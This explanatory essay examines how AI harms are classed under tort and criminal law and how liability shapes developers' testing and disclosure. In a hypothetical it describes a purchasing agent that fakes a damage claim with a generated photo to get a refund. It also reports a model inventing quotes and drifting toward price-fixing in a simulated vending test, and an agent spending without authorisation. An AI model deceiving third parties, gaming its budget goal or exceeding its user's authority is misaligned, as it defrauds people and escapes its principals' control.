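# How Classifying AI Harms as Malfunction, User Error or Intent Shapes Developers' Incentives

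## What does it mean to call an AI harm a malfunction, a user's mistake or an intentional act?

AI liability is the law that determines who pays, and sometimes who goes to prison, when an AI system causes harm. Judges and legislatures made most of it before such systems existed. In the United States the largest part is tort law, which lets one person sue another over a wrongful injury. Tort law is mostly state law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists at least three purposes for it: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. AI liability also includes criminal law, under which the state brings the case and what the accused was thinking matters more.

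People usually attribute an AI harm to a malfunction, a user's mistake or an intentional act. In a malfunction, the system plainly departs from what its makers meant it to do or what others could fairly expect of it. An intentional act may be the work of a person or perhaps of the system itself.

Harms from AI are harder to classify as malfunction, user error or intent than harms from simpler machines, because developers (the companies that build and train the systems) don't write all the rules their systems follow. A vending machine dispenses a drink as its maker specified, but a spam filter trained on examples of junk mail works out sorting rules that no programmer wrote. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch uses this contrast to explain why neither the developer nor the deployer of a modern system fully determines its behaviour in advance. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) applies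 the point to "agents", systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. An agent can do something that nobody requested or programmed but that still looks planned.

### The party-supplies agent

Suppose a woman planning a party tells an AI purchasing agent to buy tableware, balloons and folding tables for no more than $600. The agent runs on a model that a developer trained and sells by subscription, and she has ticked a box that lets it send messages without her approval. It orders from a small online shop, and the bill comes to $900. Everything arrives intact, but the agent writes to the shop that a third of the goods were broken, attaches a photograph it generated, and asks for $300 back. The shopkeeper pays. The woman learns of the refund only when the shopkeeper spots the same photograph in another customer's complaint.

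The case adapts one from *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026). In the original, an agent shopping for a party defrauds a stranger in a conversation unrelated to the shopping. The important difference is that here the lie serves the errand.

### Told as a defective product

In this version the shopkeeper sues the developer. Under products liability, someone injured by a defective product can recover damages from the business that sold it without proving that the business was careless, a rule called strict liability. The shopkeeper must show that the developer sold a product, that it was in the business of selling such products, that the product was defective when the developer sold it, and that the defect caused an injury. He doesn't have to be the developer's customer, because courts have extended the protection to bystanders.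 It is unsettled whether an AI model is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. This example assumes that the model is a product.

Most of the argument will then be about whether the product was "defective". The standard American definitions come from the Third Restatement, a scholarly summary of the law that courts often follow, and Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints them. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. An example would be a corrupted copy of the model loaded on one of the developer's servers. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The shopkeeper might argue that the developer should have included a check to stop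 the agent from reporting damage its user has not confirmed. A product has a warning defect if it lacks reasonable instructions or cautions, such as a notice that the agent sometimes invents complaints.

Only a manufacturing defect brings liability without any inquiry into what was reasonable, and the shopkeeper's case probably doesn't involve one. Herbosch (2025) points out in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that harmful outputs mostly come from training rather than from a faulty part, so courts usually treat them as design defects. Design defects do require that inquiry, which makes liability much less strict than the term "product defect" suggests.

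The shopkeeper also has a practical problem, because he cannot look inside the model and identify the flaw. In many states, the malfunction doctrine allows a court to infer a defect from the way a product failed, without proof of the specific fault. That inference gets his case to a jury, which may still disagree with him.

If he wins, he recovers compensatory damages, money meant to put him back where he was. But the Restatement's rule covers harm to persons or property, and he has lost only $300, so he would probably get nothing for the refund alone. He could claim for his stock if the agent had burnt down his stockroom.

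In this version, the important documents belong to the developer. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant internal papers, the shopkeeper's lawyer would ask for test results, training records, drafts of the warnings, and records of any safeguard the engineers considered and dropped.

### Told as the user's carelessness

Now the shopkeeper sues the host for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The host is the operator, the person using or supervising the system when the harm occurs. The shopkeeper must prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that he suffered an injury of a kind that courts recognise, and that her breach caused the injury. To prove causation, he must show that the loss would not have happened without her lapse and that the link between them was close enough to be foreseeable.

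The dispute over breach would be about that ticked box. Herbosch argues that a user's responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed decision about the tool. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program while fully aware of its error rate should be responsible for the result, while a passenger in a self-driving car mostly should not, because they have no means of judging its software. On this view, the host's responsibility depends on what the developer told her. The case against her is decent if she left the agent unsupervised after a plain notice said it might then make false claims, but weak if the box came already ticked with the word "recommended" beside it.

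But even a careless host may owe the shopkeeper nothing, because courts have been reluctant to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money unconnected to any injury or property damage. The rule is old and not specific to AI, and Ramakrishnan shows that it would defeat most negligence claims over an agent's fraud, including claims against the developer.

Developers, as well as users, can be negligent. An article in Lawfare explains that companies owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone whose person or property their activities foreseeably endanger, with narrower duties for harms such as damage to reputation. Unlike a defect claim, which concerns the product, a negligence claim against the developer concerns what people at the company did, such as how much they tested the agent and whether anyone monitored it once it was in use.

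When the user is the defendant, the main evidence is her instruction, her settings, the notifications she received and the agent's log of its own actions. This evidence can be hard to assemble. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a person's money without authorisation. A dispute like that would depend almost entirely on the record of what the user allowed.

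### Told as a fraud

Fraud, or deceit, is an intentional tort. Roughly, a person commits it by making a false statement, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true, to get someone else to act on it. The victim must reasonably act on the statement and suffer a loss as a result. Judged from the outside, the agent's message fits this description well. The photograph was false, its evident use was to get a refund, and the refund came.

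This version also avoids the obstacle that prevented recovery in the other two. The tort of deceit covers financial loss, so the shopkeeper can recover his $300. He might also receive punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Defendants who commit intentional torts are more likely to face them. A prosecutor could bring a criminal charge as well.

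But the agent is not a legal person and has no money, so the charge has to be against someone else. One way to reach another party is vicarious liability, under which one party answers for a wrong that another committed. For example, an employer may be liable when its driver hits a pedestrian while making deliveries. The employer ordinarily pays only for wrongs within the scope of the job, and courts deciding that scope look partly at the employee's motive, as Geistfeld (2024) notes. An employee who pursues a separate course of conduct that isn't meant to serve any purpose of the employer is acting outside that scope.

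Several scholars would treat AI agents the same way. If a court agreed, the host or the developer might be liable for the false refund claim, because the claim kept the shopping within budget. In Ramakrishnan's original example, the fraud is unrelated to the errand, which makes the employment analogy "highly strained", in the article's words. Either way, extending vicarious liability to software would be a large step for a court.

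The other way is to show that a human defendant had the mental element, meaning the state of mind that the offence or intentional tort requires. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, ranks these states of mind by culpability. The right-hand column applies each one to the developer of the purchasing agent.

| State of mind | What the Code requires | The developer on that rung |
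|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious aim to bring about the result | Trains the agent to invent damage claims, so that its customers save money |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | Sees invented claims in nearly every test that runs over budget, and releases the agent |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Reads a report of a few invented claims, and releases the agent unchanged |
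| Negligence | Failure to notice such a risk when one should have | Never tests what the agent does when a bill exceeds the budget |

The risk can be the same in negligence and recklessness, but only recklessness requires that someone was aware of it. (Negligence under the Code also requires a gross lapse, which is more than the ordinary carelessness that suffices in tort.) A developer that was only negligent has not committed fraud, whatever its agent wrote to the shopkeeper. To prove more than negligence, the shopkeeper's lawyer needs not just design files but records that show who had read what by which date, such as emails, incident reports or minutes of the meeting that approved the release.

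### What the machine did and what its maker knew

Describing the harm as fraud conflates two separate questions. The first is whether the system's behaviour looks purposeful, meaning that it pursued a goal, chose means that suited that goal and worked around obstacles. The second is what the developer knew or wanted.

There is decent evidence that buying agents can behave purposefully in this sense. In 2026 the safety company Andon Labs set AI models to run competing simulated vending-machine businesses. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes while negotiating with suppliers. It also recognised at one point that price-fixing could break American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. The competition was only simulated, as Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way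 to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reported, so the result is weak evidence of how the same model would treat a real supplier. It does show that the model made false statements that served a goal, but it doesn't show what Anthropic wanted.

Some scholars doubt that software can intend anything, but Ramakrishnan thinks an agent has an intention in the sense that matters for tort if it can pursue ends in service of its goals, whether or not it is conscious. Even if that is right, we can't infer the developer's state of mind from the agent's intention. We also can't infer whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing the agent, which Ramakrishnan thinks is the question a court should ask.

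Researchers call a model "misaligned" when it pursues ends that its developer did not want. Suppose the developer rewarded the purchasing agent during training for finishing under budget but never checked how it did so. The agent learned that complaints bring refunds, which lower the total. Its message to the shopkeeper was purposeful, though the developer was only careless. The same split is common among people, as when a bank negligently fails to supervise an employee who commits fraud. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a claim of that kind against an investment bank, over purely financial losses, because the bank knew or should have known that its employee was a special risk. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a comparable duty for developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be fraud in a human.

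The reverse can also happen. Suppose a simple bug makes an agent send the "arrived broken" form after every order, whatever the price. A manager at the developer notices, sees that customers rather like the refunds, and leaves the bug alone until the end of the party season. The developer is at least reckless, even though the agent has no goal and is only malfunctioning.

Purposeful behaviour can also be a malfunction. Ramakrishnan proposes a version of the malfunction doctrine for negligence cases, under which conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it could count as the malfunction. The shopkeeper could then show a jury the false photograph as evidence that the developer had been careless, without further proof of what went wrong inside the company.

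### Why the parties fight over the label

The shopkeeper does not have to choose one category at the outset. In many states he can plead both negligence and a design defect, and add fraud if he has grounds for it. The defendants have stronger preferences. The developer would prefer to blame a customer who ticked a box, while the host would prefer to blame a product that lied on her behalf without her knowledge. The developer may even accept talk of intention if it is attributed to the machine, because saying that an agent "went rogue" can suggest that nobody is at fault.

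The penalty also depends on the label. For one false refund claim, it ranges from nothing, under the rule on pure economic loss, through $300 for deceit, to punitive damages or prosecution if someone at the developer knew. An allegation of user error exposes the host's settings and messages, a defect claim exposes the engineering records, and a fraud claim exposes the correspondence of the people who approved the release. For a developer with an awkward test report on file, which records are exposed may matter more than the damages, and this affects whether running the test was in the company's interest.

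## How can liability make a developer test less or reveal less?

A developer tests an AI system to learn whether it needs, for example, a repair or a warning. But an injured person's lawyer may later obtain the test report. Liability therefore gives the developer reasons both to test and not to test, and which are stronger depends heavily on how courts calculate damages.

Steven Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) analyses the incentive to test. In this line of work, people whose activities may hurt others can pay to find out how severe the harm could be. Under strict liability, they buy the amount of information that is best for society, because they pay for all the harm they cause and so a test that would save society money saves them the same amount. This reasoning assumes that a developer's liability equals the harm whether or not the developer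 looked for the problem beforehand, which is often untrue under real liability rules.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI system that runs the heating in office buildings. All amounts here are in millions of dollars. With probability 0.2, the system has a flaw that will let pipes freeze and burst, causing 50 of damage. A test costs 1 and always finds the flaw if it exists. Repair then costs either 20 or 80, with equal chance, and the developer learns which only after finding the flaw. ("Repair" means the cheapest way of preventing the damage, which might be withdrawing the product.)

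If nobody tests, the expected cost to society is 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the developer tests and finds a flaw, repairing it is worthwhile at a cost of 20 but not at 80, because the repair prevents only 50 of damage. A discovered flaw therefore costs society either 20 or 50, an average of 35. Including the 1 spent on the test, the expected cost with testing is 1 + 0.2 × 35 = 8, which is 2 less than without it.

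The developer, however, looks at its own costs, which depend on the liability rule. In the last row, *q* is the chance that, if the pipes burst, a court holds the developer liable for not having tested.

| Liability rule | Developer's cost if it tests | Developer's cost if it doesn't | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, compensation only | 1 + 0.2 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 50) = 8 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Yes |
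| Strict liability, damages tripled for known flaws | 1 + 0.2 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 80) = 11 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | No |
| Strict liability, damages always tripled | 1 + 0.2 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 80) = 11 | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | Yes |
| Liability only for known flaws | 1 + 0.2 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 50) = 8 | 0 | No |
| Negligence | 1 + 0.2 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 0) = 3 | 0.2 × 50 × *q* = 10*q* | If *q* is above 0.3 |

Under strict liability for compensation, the developer's figures match society's, so it tests.

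Tripling the damages for known flaws raises the developer's cost of shipping one to 150, so the developer would instead spend 80 on a repair that costs more than the harm it prevents. The chance of finding such a flaw makes testing more expensive than not testing. A much smaller penalty would have the same effect. Testing costs 3 plus a tenth of whatever the developer loses on a flaw that is expensive to repair, so it stops being worthwhile once that loss passes 70, which happens when damages exceed 1.4 times the harm.

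The developer avoids the test because the extra damages depend on what it knew, not just because they are large. If courts tripled damages for every flaw, known or unknown, not testing would cost the developer 30, so it would test. It would still make the wasteful repair, however, and the total cost to society would be 11, which is more than if nobody had tested. Actual punitive damages are closer to the version that depends on knowledge, because a test report can help prove that the company was reckless.

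A rule that makes the developer liable only for flaws it knew about gives it the strongest reason not to test. The developer pays nothing if it doesn't test, but would pay an average of 7 in repairs and damages if it did, even if the test itself were free.

Negligence is harder to assess because the result depends on how courts treat a company that never tested. If the developer tests and finds a flaw that costs 20 to repair, a reasonable company would repair it, so the developer does. If the repair costs 80, leaving the flaw alone is reasonable, so the developer owes nothing and the owners of the buildings bear the damage. Testing therefore costs the developer only 3, while not testing costs 10*q*, so the developer tests if *q* is above 0.3.

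The figure of 3 is correct only if jurors accept the developer's reasoning. They may be appalled that the developer found a flaw, compared 80 with 50 and shipped the product anyway. If jurors always held the developer liable for this, testing would cost 8 again, and *q* would have to exceed 0.8.

The building owners must also show causation, meaning that a test would have prevented the damage. In half of the cases it wouldn't have, because the developer would reasonably have left the flaw in place. If courts can tell these cases apart, *q* can't be higher than 0.5. The developer then tests only if courts hold it liable in more than 60% of the cases in which a test would have helped. If courts hold it liable in all of those cases, not testing costs the developer 5 and testing costs it 3, so it saves 2 by testing, the same amount that society saves.

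### Monitoring inside the company

A developer keeps learning about its system after release, through logs, customer complaints and staff reports. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), by the law professor Jennifer Arlen, examines a similar kind of internal monitoring by companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring staff deters some offences but makes the remaining ones easier for the authorities to discover. If the increase in detection outweighs the deterrence, a company that monitors its staff can expect to pay more in fines than one that doesn't.

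Suppose, using invented numbers, that without monitoring a company's employees would commit ten offences a year, prosecutors would discover one of them, and the fine is $5 million per offence. The company expects to pay $5 million a year. Monitoring prevents four of the offences, but its records let prosecutors discover half of the other six, so the company expects to pay $15 million, plus the cost of the monitoring. Raising the fine widens the gap, because the monitored company pays it three times as often.

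Arlen and Reinier Kraakman developed the argument in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), which favours lower penalties for companies that police themselves. With these numbers, monitoring would save a company money only if the fine for a company that monitors fell below about $1.7 million.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that keeps detailed logs of what its agents do. However, monitoring may deter an employee who knows about it, while logging prevents an AI system's mistakes only if someone reads the logs and fixes the system. A developer that ignores its logs creates extra evidence without reducing harm.

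### Telling customers about the risk

A developer that has learned about a risk must also decide whether to tell its customers. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that a legal duty to disclose risks can lead firms to learn less about them.

In the model, each firm sells a product of unknown danger and can pay to find out how dangerous it is. Customers know the average danger but can't tell whether a particular firm has investigated. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm announces good news and withholds bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because they can't tell whether it is withholding bad news or never investigated.

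Extending one of the paper's numerical examples shows how large the effect is. The product costs nothing to make. 90% of customers value it at 5, and the rest value it at 7. The customer bears the expected harm, which is 4 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, for an average of 4.4.

- **If disclosure is mandatory**, a firm that hasn't investigated can charge 5 − 4.4 = 0.6 and sell to everyone. A firm that investigates and learns that the harm is 4 can charge 1 and sell to everyone. If it learns that the harm is 6, it must say so, and it can then sell only to the 10% who value the product at 7, for a profit of 0.1 per potential customer. Its average profit is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Investigating is worth 0.82 − 0.6 = 0.22.
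- **If disclosure is voluntary**, suppose that half of the firms investigate. Out of 100 firms, 40 announce that the harm is 4. The other 60 are silent, of which 50 don't know and 10 are hiding a harm of 6. The average harm among the silent firms is about 4.67, so they can charge about 0.33 and sell to everyone. A firm that investigates makes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.33, or about 0.87. Investigating is worth about 0.87 − 0.33 = 0.53.

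The right to stay silent more than doubles the value of investigating, partly because bad news is less costly when a firm can hide it, and partly because customers' suspicion lowers the profits of firms that don't investigate. But firms hiding a harm of 6 sell mostly to customers for whom the product is worth only 5, so most of their sales do more harm than good. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either allowing silence or requiring disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple condition for telling which.

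Adding negligence liability to the model gives the same results as having no liability, because firms take exactly the care that courts require and so are never liable. Under strict liability, customers know that the firm will compensate them, so they stop caring how dangerous the product is, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. Information about danger still affects what people buy, because a firm that discovers a high risk expects to pay more compensation and raises its price. If customers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals, a firm under strict liability wants to announce bad news, because it pays less compensation when customers are careful.

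This is a good argument for strict liability, but some of its assumptions fit AI badly. The model assumes that the people harmed are the customers. In the earlier example of the party-supplies agent, the victim was a shopkeeper who never bought the product, and the host may not mind much if the agent sometimes cheats shopkeepers. Customers may also be too trusting. In a related model, from *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of customers who always assume a product is safe weakens a firm's incentive to disclose voluntarily.

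The model also leaves out the use of disclosed information as evidence. In the model, a firm is reluctant to disclose bad news only because sales fall. In a real lawsuit, a plaintiff may also be able to use the disclosure to help prove that the product caused the injury or that the company knew about the danger. That risk could still discourage disclosure after a move to strict liability.

### Would strict liability solve the evidence problem?

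Ramakrishnan thinks it would not, and defends negligence as the main rule for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The opposing position comes mainly from Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI. Ramakrishnan quotes and answers his arguments.

They agree that negligence cases can be hard to prove. Weil says a victim must show that the developer skipped a test and that the test would have prevented the injury. This is the causation problem from the heating example, and it is worse when nobody can trace how a model produced its output. Under strict liability, the victim wouldn't need to prove anything about the missing test. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. For example, in a 1998 federal appeal, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind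 of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. I think this is a good reply for cases that reach a jury, but it requires strong evidence of carelessness, which may not exist if the developer kept few records.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer would still have reasons to avoid creating evidence. Even if victims no longer had to prove carelessness, proof of it could bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. The heating example has such a rule, which triples damages for known flaws. Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would have a serious drawback, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

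Removing punitive damages would not be enough, because under either rule victims must prove that the product caused their injury. Suppose the heating developer is strictly liable for compensation only, and building owners can always prove their case if a test report exists. If they could prove it less than 80% of the time without a report, not testing would cost the developer less than 8, so it wouldn't test.

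Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could even make this problem worse, and gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a model. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can run a private copy, and the victim of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Suppose an attack does $50 million of damage, and victims can prove the model's role 90% of the time with logs and 30% without. Under strict liability, each attack costs the developer an average of $45 million if it keeps logs and $15 million if it publishes the weights. Publishing therefore saves the developer money unless it makes attacks more than three times as likely.

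Under negligence, a developer that chose the servers because they were safer would have a good defence and might pay nothing, while one that published the weights carelessly would still risk the $15 million. That supports Ramakrishnan's argument only if a court would consider the publication careless. Ramakrishnan also thinks publishing weights can be justified because it allows independent safety research and helps defenders. Courts may therefore often excuse it, and in those cases negligence wouldn't push the developer towards keeping logs either.

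### When the developer can't pay

Liability is also a weaker incentive when a company expects to pay for only part of the harm. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives two reasons: victims may not sue, and the company may not have enough money. Suppose the heating developer has assets of only 25. Under strict liability, not testing costs it 0.2 × 25 = 5, while testing costs 1 + 0.2 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 25) = 5.5, so it doesn't test. It would break even with assets of 30, well below the damage of 50. Under negligence, the same developer would test if it was sure a court would blame it for not doing so, because not testing would cost it 5 and testing would cost 3.

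Ramakrishnan makes this kind of argument against strict liability for catastrophes. A company that a trillion dollars of damage would bankrupt loses nothing more if the damage is five trillion, so strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster. A negligence rule does give it a reason, because a company that took reasonable care might escape liability altogether.

Ramakrishnan also gives a more detailed example, in which a developer worth $5 billion chooses between three safety regimes and a possible catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage. The first three columns below come from the example, and the last two follow from them. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

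| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can spend 50 on it and owe nothing. But if courts accept only the comprehensive regime, complying would cost the developer 200, while keeping the basic regime and risking bankruptcy would cost 60, so it keeps the basic regime. In this example, negligence therefore improves on strict liability only if courts ask for less than society would want, and even then it doesn't come close to solving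 the problem.

Real companies may care about bankruptcy more than this arithmetic implies. Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule strengthens the position of a company's lawyers, because they can tell executives that following the best testing practices offers some protection. They couldn't make that argument under strict liability.

### Whether to release at all

Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something from how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at greater risk, however carefully the driver drives. A court in a negligence case wouldn't consider whether the view was worth that risk. Under strict liability, the driver would have to consider it, because they would pay for any accident.

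Weil applies this distinction to the most advanced AI, which may develop dangerous behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. If that behaviour causes harm, a court can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken, so Weil concludes that negligence law doesn't cover the harm, even if the developer should never have released the model.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts can treat the release itself as negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts usually give juries broad instructions about reasonable care that don't mention the economists' distinction. If a developer released a model and then told a jury it had no way to make the model safe, the developer might have to pay punitive damages.

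This seems right about the decision to release a model, but Weil's argument is still persuasive about how widely to deploy it. If it was reasonable to release a model to some customers, a court is unlikely to examine whether adding another thousand was worth the added risk. A strictly liable developer would have to consider that every time it expanded access.

Strict liability makes developers pay for the harm their models do without paying them for benefits to other people. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, the developer may train it to refuse far too often. Weil would reward such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a general subsidy for AI wouldn't change what the developer gains or loses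 from answering a particular question.

### What lawsuits bring to light

The public can learn about a risk from a lawsuit as well as from a developer that chooses to investigate and disclose it. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira use this to argue for negligence rules in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), which Ramakrishnan discusses. To prove carelessness, a victim's lawyers have to investigate which precautions the company considered, what its staff said about them and why it rejected some. If those facts become public, they can damage the company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Under strict liability, the lawyers have less reason to look for these facts, because they can win without proving carelessness.

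Ramakrishnan accepts much of this but would use the malfunction doctrine for negligence cases, described earlier, to let some victims reach a jury without such an investigation. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, for example, it seems unfair to make the family pay for a longer lawsuit so that the public can learn more. Ramakrishnan also expects lawyers to keep investigating, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase damages.

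The prospect of larger damages gives lawyers a reason to search a developer's records, but it also gives the developer a reason not to create them. Discovery works well against a company that has run tests and written down the results, but it is much less useful against one that avoided testing because it anticipated a lawsuit, unless the court treats the missing tests as negligence.

Ramakrishnan concludes that changing the liability rule can't fully solve this problem, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating risks before anyone is hurt. In Shavell's model of liability and regulation, using both is also generally better than relying on either alone. In the heating example, an inspector with the power to require the test could make the developer run it even if testing wasn't in the developer's own interest, but only if the inspector knew which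 test to ask for.

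## Is there evidence that firms behave this way?

It is hard to tell whether companies avoid learning about risks, because a test nobody ran leaves no record. The most useful evidence that they do comes from studies of chemicals, cybersecurity and social media, while studies of hospitals and car recalls provide some evidence against it. None of these studies surveyed AI developers, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

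### Chemicals that nobody tested

Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical usually can't win a lawsuit without scientific evidence that the chemical causes cancer. Wagner argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that this requirement rewards manufacturers for not studying their products. The law professor Margaret Berger published a similar argument the same year, and Ramakrishnan cites her explanation of why a company may rationally decide that testing and disclosure are against its interests.

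Manufacturers left many chemicals untested. In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce. The figure was 38% for pesticides and 25% for drugs. People harmed by any of these products had to prove causation, but regulators generally required tests of pesticides and drugs before sale. The comparison suggests that a legal duty to test works better than liability alone. It doesn't show that liability discouraged testing, because manufacturers might have tested just as little if nobody could sue them.

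Wagner also studied 43 chemicals for which safety information was scarce. For each, Wagner counted the patents that mentioned it, the studies of its health effects, and the court opinions about injuries it had allegedly caused. The correlation between patents and long-term animal studies was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Companies were finding new uses for some chemicals whose long-term safety had barely been studied. The correlation between court opinions and epidemiological studies, which look for disease in exposed people, was 0.94.

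The second figure doesn't by itself show that research attracts lawsuits, because lawsuits can also attract research. Wagner describes this happening with Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Lawsuits increased after a 1979 study suggested a link to birth defects, and the lawsuits then led more scientists to study the drug. A dangerous chemical might also interest scientists and lawyers independently. The 43 chemicals weren't a random sample, and a few heavily litigated ones could account for most of the correlation.

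The figure is also limited as evidence about manufacturers because the correlation is mostly about research by outsiders. Of the human studies whose authorship Wagner could trace, 95% came from universities or research institutions, although manufacturers may have paid for some of them. Wagner was puzzled to find no apparent correlation between court opinions and long-term animal studies.

Bendectin also shows that a company can have reasons to avoid testing a fairly safe product. Scientists eventually agreed that the drug was at most a weak cause of birth defects, but by then its manufacturer, Merrell, had withdrawn it. In the earlier heating example, the test was always right. Testing is riskier for a company if a study can raise a false alarm and a jury may not believe a later study that corrects it. Merrell's own research didn't help it much once the lawsuits had started, because plaintiffs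 could use any evidence of harm and dismiss favorable results as biased.

Wagner's case histories are more direct evidence of manufacturers' choices. A.H. Robins had been selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, for almost three years when its project coordinator wrote that it was about time to collect data on how conditions in the womb affected the device. Johnson & Johnson received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons between 1975 and 1980. When a customer cooperated, the company checked the tampons left in the box against its manufacturing specifications but did no other testing. That check could find a manufacturing defect but not a dangerous design. Government scientists later linked tampon use to toxic shock syndrome, which was sometimes fatal.

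These cases are memorable because they ended badly, whereas a company that tested a product, found a problem and quietly dropped it would probably not appear in a law review. Ignorance also wasn't always profitable. According to plaintiffs' lawyers, recalling the Dalkon Shield in 1974 would have cost Robins about $50 million, while defending it cost nearly $500 million in settlements and legal bills.

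Wagner accepts that nobody can currently prove that liability rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about hazards. Manufacturers had many other reasons not to test, which would remain even if victims couldn't sue. Testing whether one chemical could cause cancer cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s. Customers rarely knew or cared whether a manufacturer had done it, and competitors could use the results for free. Managers could expect to change jobs before anyone became ill. Wagner (2004) adds that documenting a hazard may attract more regulation.

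The chemical evidence concerns slow poisoning, so it is more relevant to gradual AI harms, such as a chatbot's effect on the mental health of people who use it for years. To prove that kind of harm, victims may need studies of large numbers of users, and the developer has most of the data. Many other AI harms happen quickly. When a purchasing agent sends a false refund claim, for example, the loss is immediate and there may be a log of the message.

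### Investigations without a written report

A company that suffers a cyberattack needs to find out how the attackers got in, so it can't easily avoid learning what went wrong, but it can choose what to write down. Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyer out of discovery, and a related rule protects material that the company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the technical investigators, these rules may protect their findings too.

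For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people, including investigators, insurers, regulators and 23 lawyers, between 2020 and 2022. All 23 lawyers said they didn't always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

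Court rulings involving the bank Capital One in 2020 and the company Rutter's in 2021 made lawyers doubt that privilege would protect these reports. One lawyer interviewed estimated that investigators wrote reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% since. Several others described a similar change. Reports are unlikely to have become less useful to engineers at that point, so the greater risk of having to hand them over is a plausible explanation.

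This evidence is limited. Schwarcz and colleagues say that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They chose many of the lawyers for their ties to insurers or expertise in cyberattacks, and didn't interview companies' general counsels. Some interviewees also suspected that specialist law firms exaggerate the importance of privilege to stay in charge of investigations, so part of what looks like fear of liability may be lawyers protecting their own business.

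Lawyers were more willing to request a report if the client had good security or the attack hadn't affected anyone, and less willing if the investigation had found very poor security. The existing reports therefore probably make companies look better defended than they are. Several lawyers also wanted to keep recommendations out of writing. One described a client that receives nine recommendations, follows three, and then suffers an attack that one of the other six would have prevented. This is the penalty for knowledge from the earlier models, and it discourages investigators from giving advice the client might need.

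These findings probably apply fairly well to an AI developer after an accident, because it would face the same American discovery rules and might hire the same law firms. The findings are weaker evidence about testing before release, when there is no accident to investigate and the developer can decide not to look for problems.

### Meta's research on young users

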